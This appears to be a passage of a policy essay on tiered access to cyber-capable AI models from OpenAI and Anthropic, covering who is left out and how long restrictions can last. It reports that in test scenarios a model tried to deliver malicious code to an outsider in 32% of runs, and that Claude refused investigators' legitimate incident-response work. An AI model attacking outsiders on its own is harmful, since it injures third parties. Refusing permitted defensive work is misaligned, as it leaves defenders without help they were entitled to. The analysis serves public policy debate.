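OpenAI initially gave access to more people, with fewer conditions. Its February programme, described in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, offered $10 million of credits for defensive work and banned stealing data, making malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the company was moving from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses their requests less often. It also gave the model to evaluators at government institutes in the United States and Britain.

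In June OpenAI let approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This lets many more organisations benefit without OpenAI having to check each one, but it leaves some of the checking to the vendors.

Access to the strongest models then narrowed. In August OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5th, only a small number of approved customers had access at first. By the autumn both OpenAI and Anthropic had tiered access, which Anthropic reached by widening a short list and OpenAI by adding a short list to a wide programme.

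GPT-6 Cyber also differs from its predecessors in its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. This training matters because checking customers does not stop an agent from attacking outsiders on its own. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls GPT-6 Cyber an Astra model, and in AISI's scenarios GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. Running the same scenarios on GPT-6 Cyber would show how much the training helped.

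### Who gets left out

Restricted access can fail the people it is meant to help. In July, Claude refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, so they used an open-weight model instead. The refusal delayed them somewhat but probably didn't change the outcome. It also protected nobody, because an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of work, but a victim has to apply before the break-in. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Organisations should therefore register in advance. Most small ones won't, so AI companies also need a way to approve a victim within an hour.

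Independent researchers lose more, because an individual can get Defense Access to check whether a flaw is real, but Anthropic allows only organisations with Red Team Access to develop exploits. The guide describes the evidence Anthropic wants from companies' own attack teams, testing firms and government teams, and a university laboratory doesn't fit well into any of these groups. Much of the research in this field comes from universities and individuals, and the EFF pointed out in 2015 that they often have to build an exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

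O'Shei's main complaint is that large companies can pass the checks and pay for the models, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source code those companies depend on receive the resulting reports. He gives no evidence of how many maintainers this affects, and both companies have tried to help. Maintainers can apply to Anthropic as individuals, and since October 8th Anthropic has offered open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. The price of using a Mythos model has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens in April to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

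Free scans don't solve the shortage of people to repair what they find, though. Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it hadn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This suggests that funding repairs would now do more good than admitting more people who can search.

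A private company and the American government choose which organisations may test critical infrastructure with the best tools, and a European grid operator has no say in that choice. The June order showed that access can disappear overnight. Happe and colleagues point out that American and Chinese firms supply most of the models people use, and they suggest public funding for models trained elsewhere. That would take years, and the new developers would also have to decide whom to admit.

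### How long restrictions can last

Access controls on one company's model protect people only until attackers can get an equally good model without controls. The best open-weight models are some months behind. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. That period runs from this month to next June.

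Open-weight models trail closed ones by much more on some tasks than on others. In Luo and colleagues' test of known vulnerabilities, the best open-weight model broke into about three-quarters as many servers as the best closed one. In ExploitGym, which required writing new exploits, the open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited 4 of the intended flaws and the closed Mythos Preview exploited 157. Restrictions on closed models therefore probably do little to prevent attacks that use ready-made exploits, but for now they probably do a good deal to prevent attacks that need new ones. Open-weight models also need expensive hardware, although criminals can rent it or use smaller models. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models were competitive at gaining administrator rights on Linux machines.

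A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. In an invented example, a project has 60 serious flaws that a restricted model can find, its maintainers can repair 6 a month, and an equally capable open-weight model will be released in nine months. If the maintainers get access immediately, they will have repaired 54 flaws by then, leaving 6. If they wait three months for approval, they will have repaired 36, leaving 24. With enough help to repair 12 a month, they could repair all 60 in time even after the wait.

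Once attackers can do the same work with an open-weight model, the case for blocking it in a commercial model becomes much weaker. The block may still stop a few careless criminals, and a company can at least see what people do with its own model. But it mostly hinders defenders who refuse to use an uncontrolled model or whose employers forbid it. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise in advance to relax a restriction when open-weight models match their own models' score on an agreed test. That would be an if-then statement like Carlini's, except that the promised action is to give more people access.
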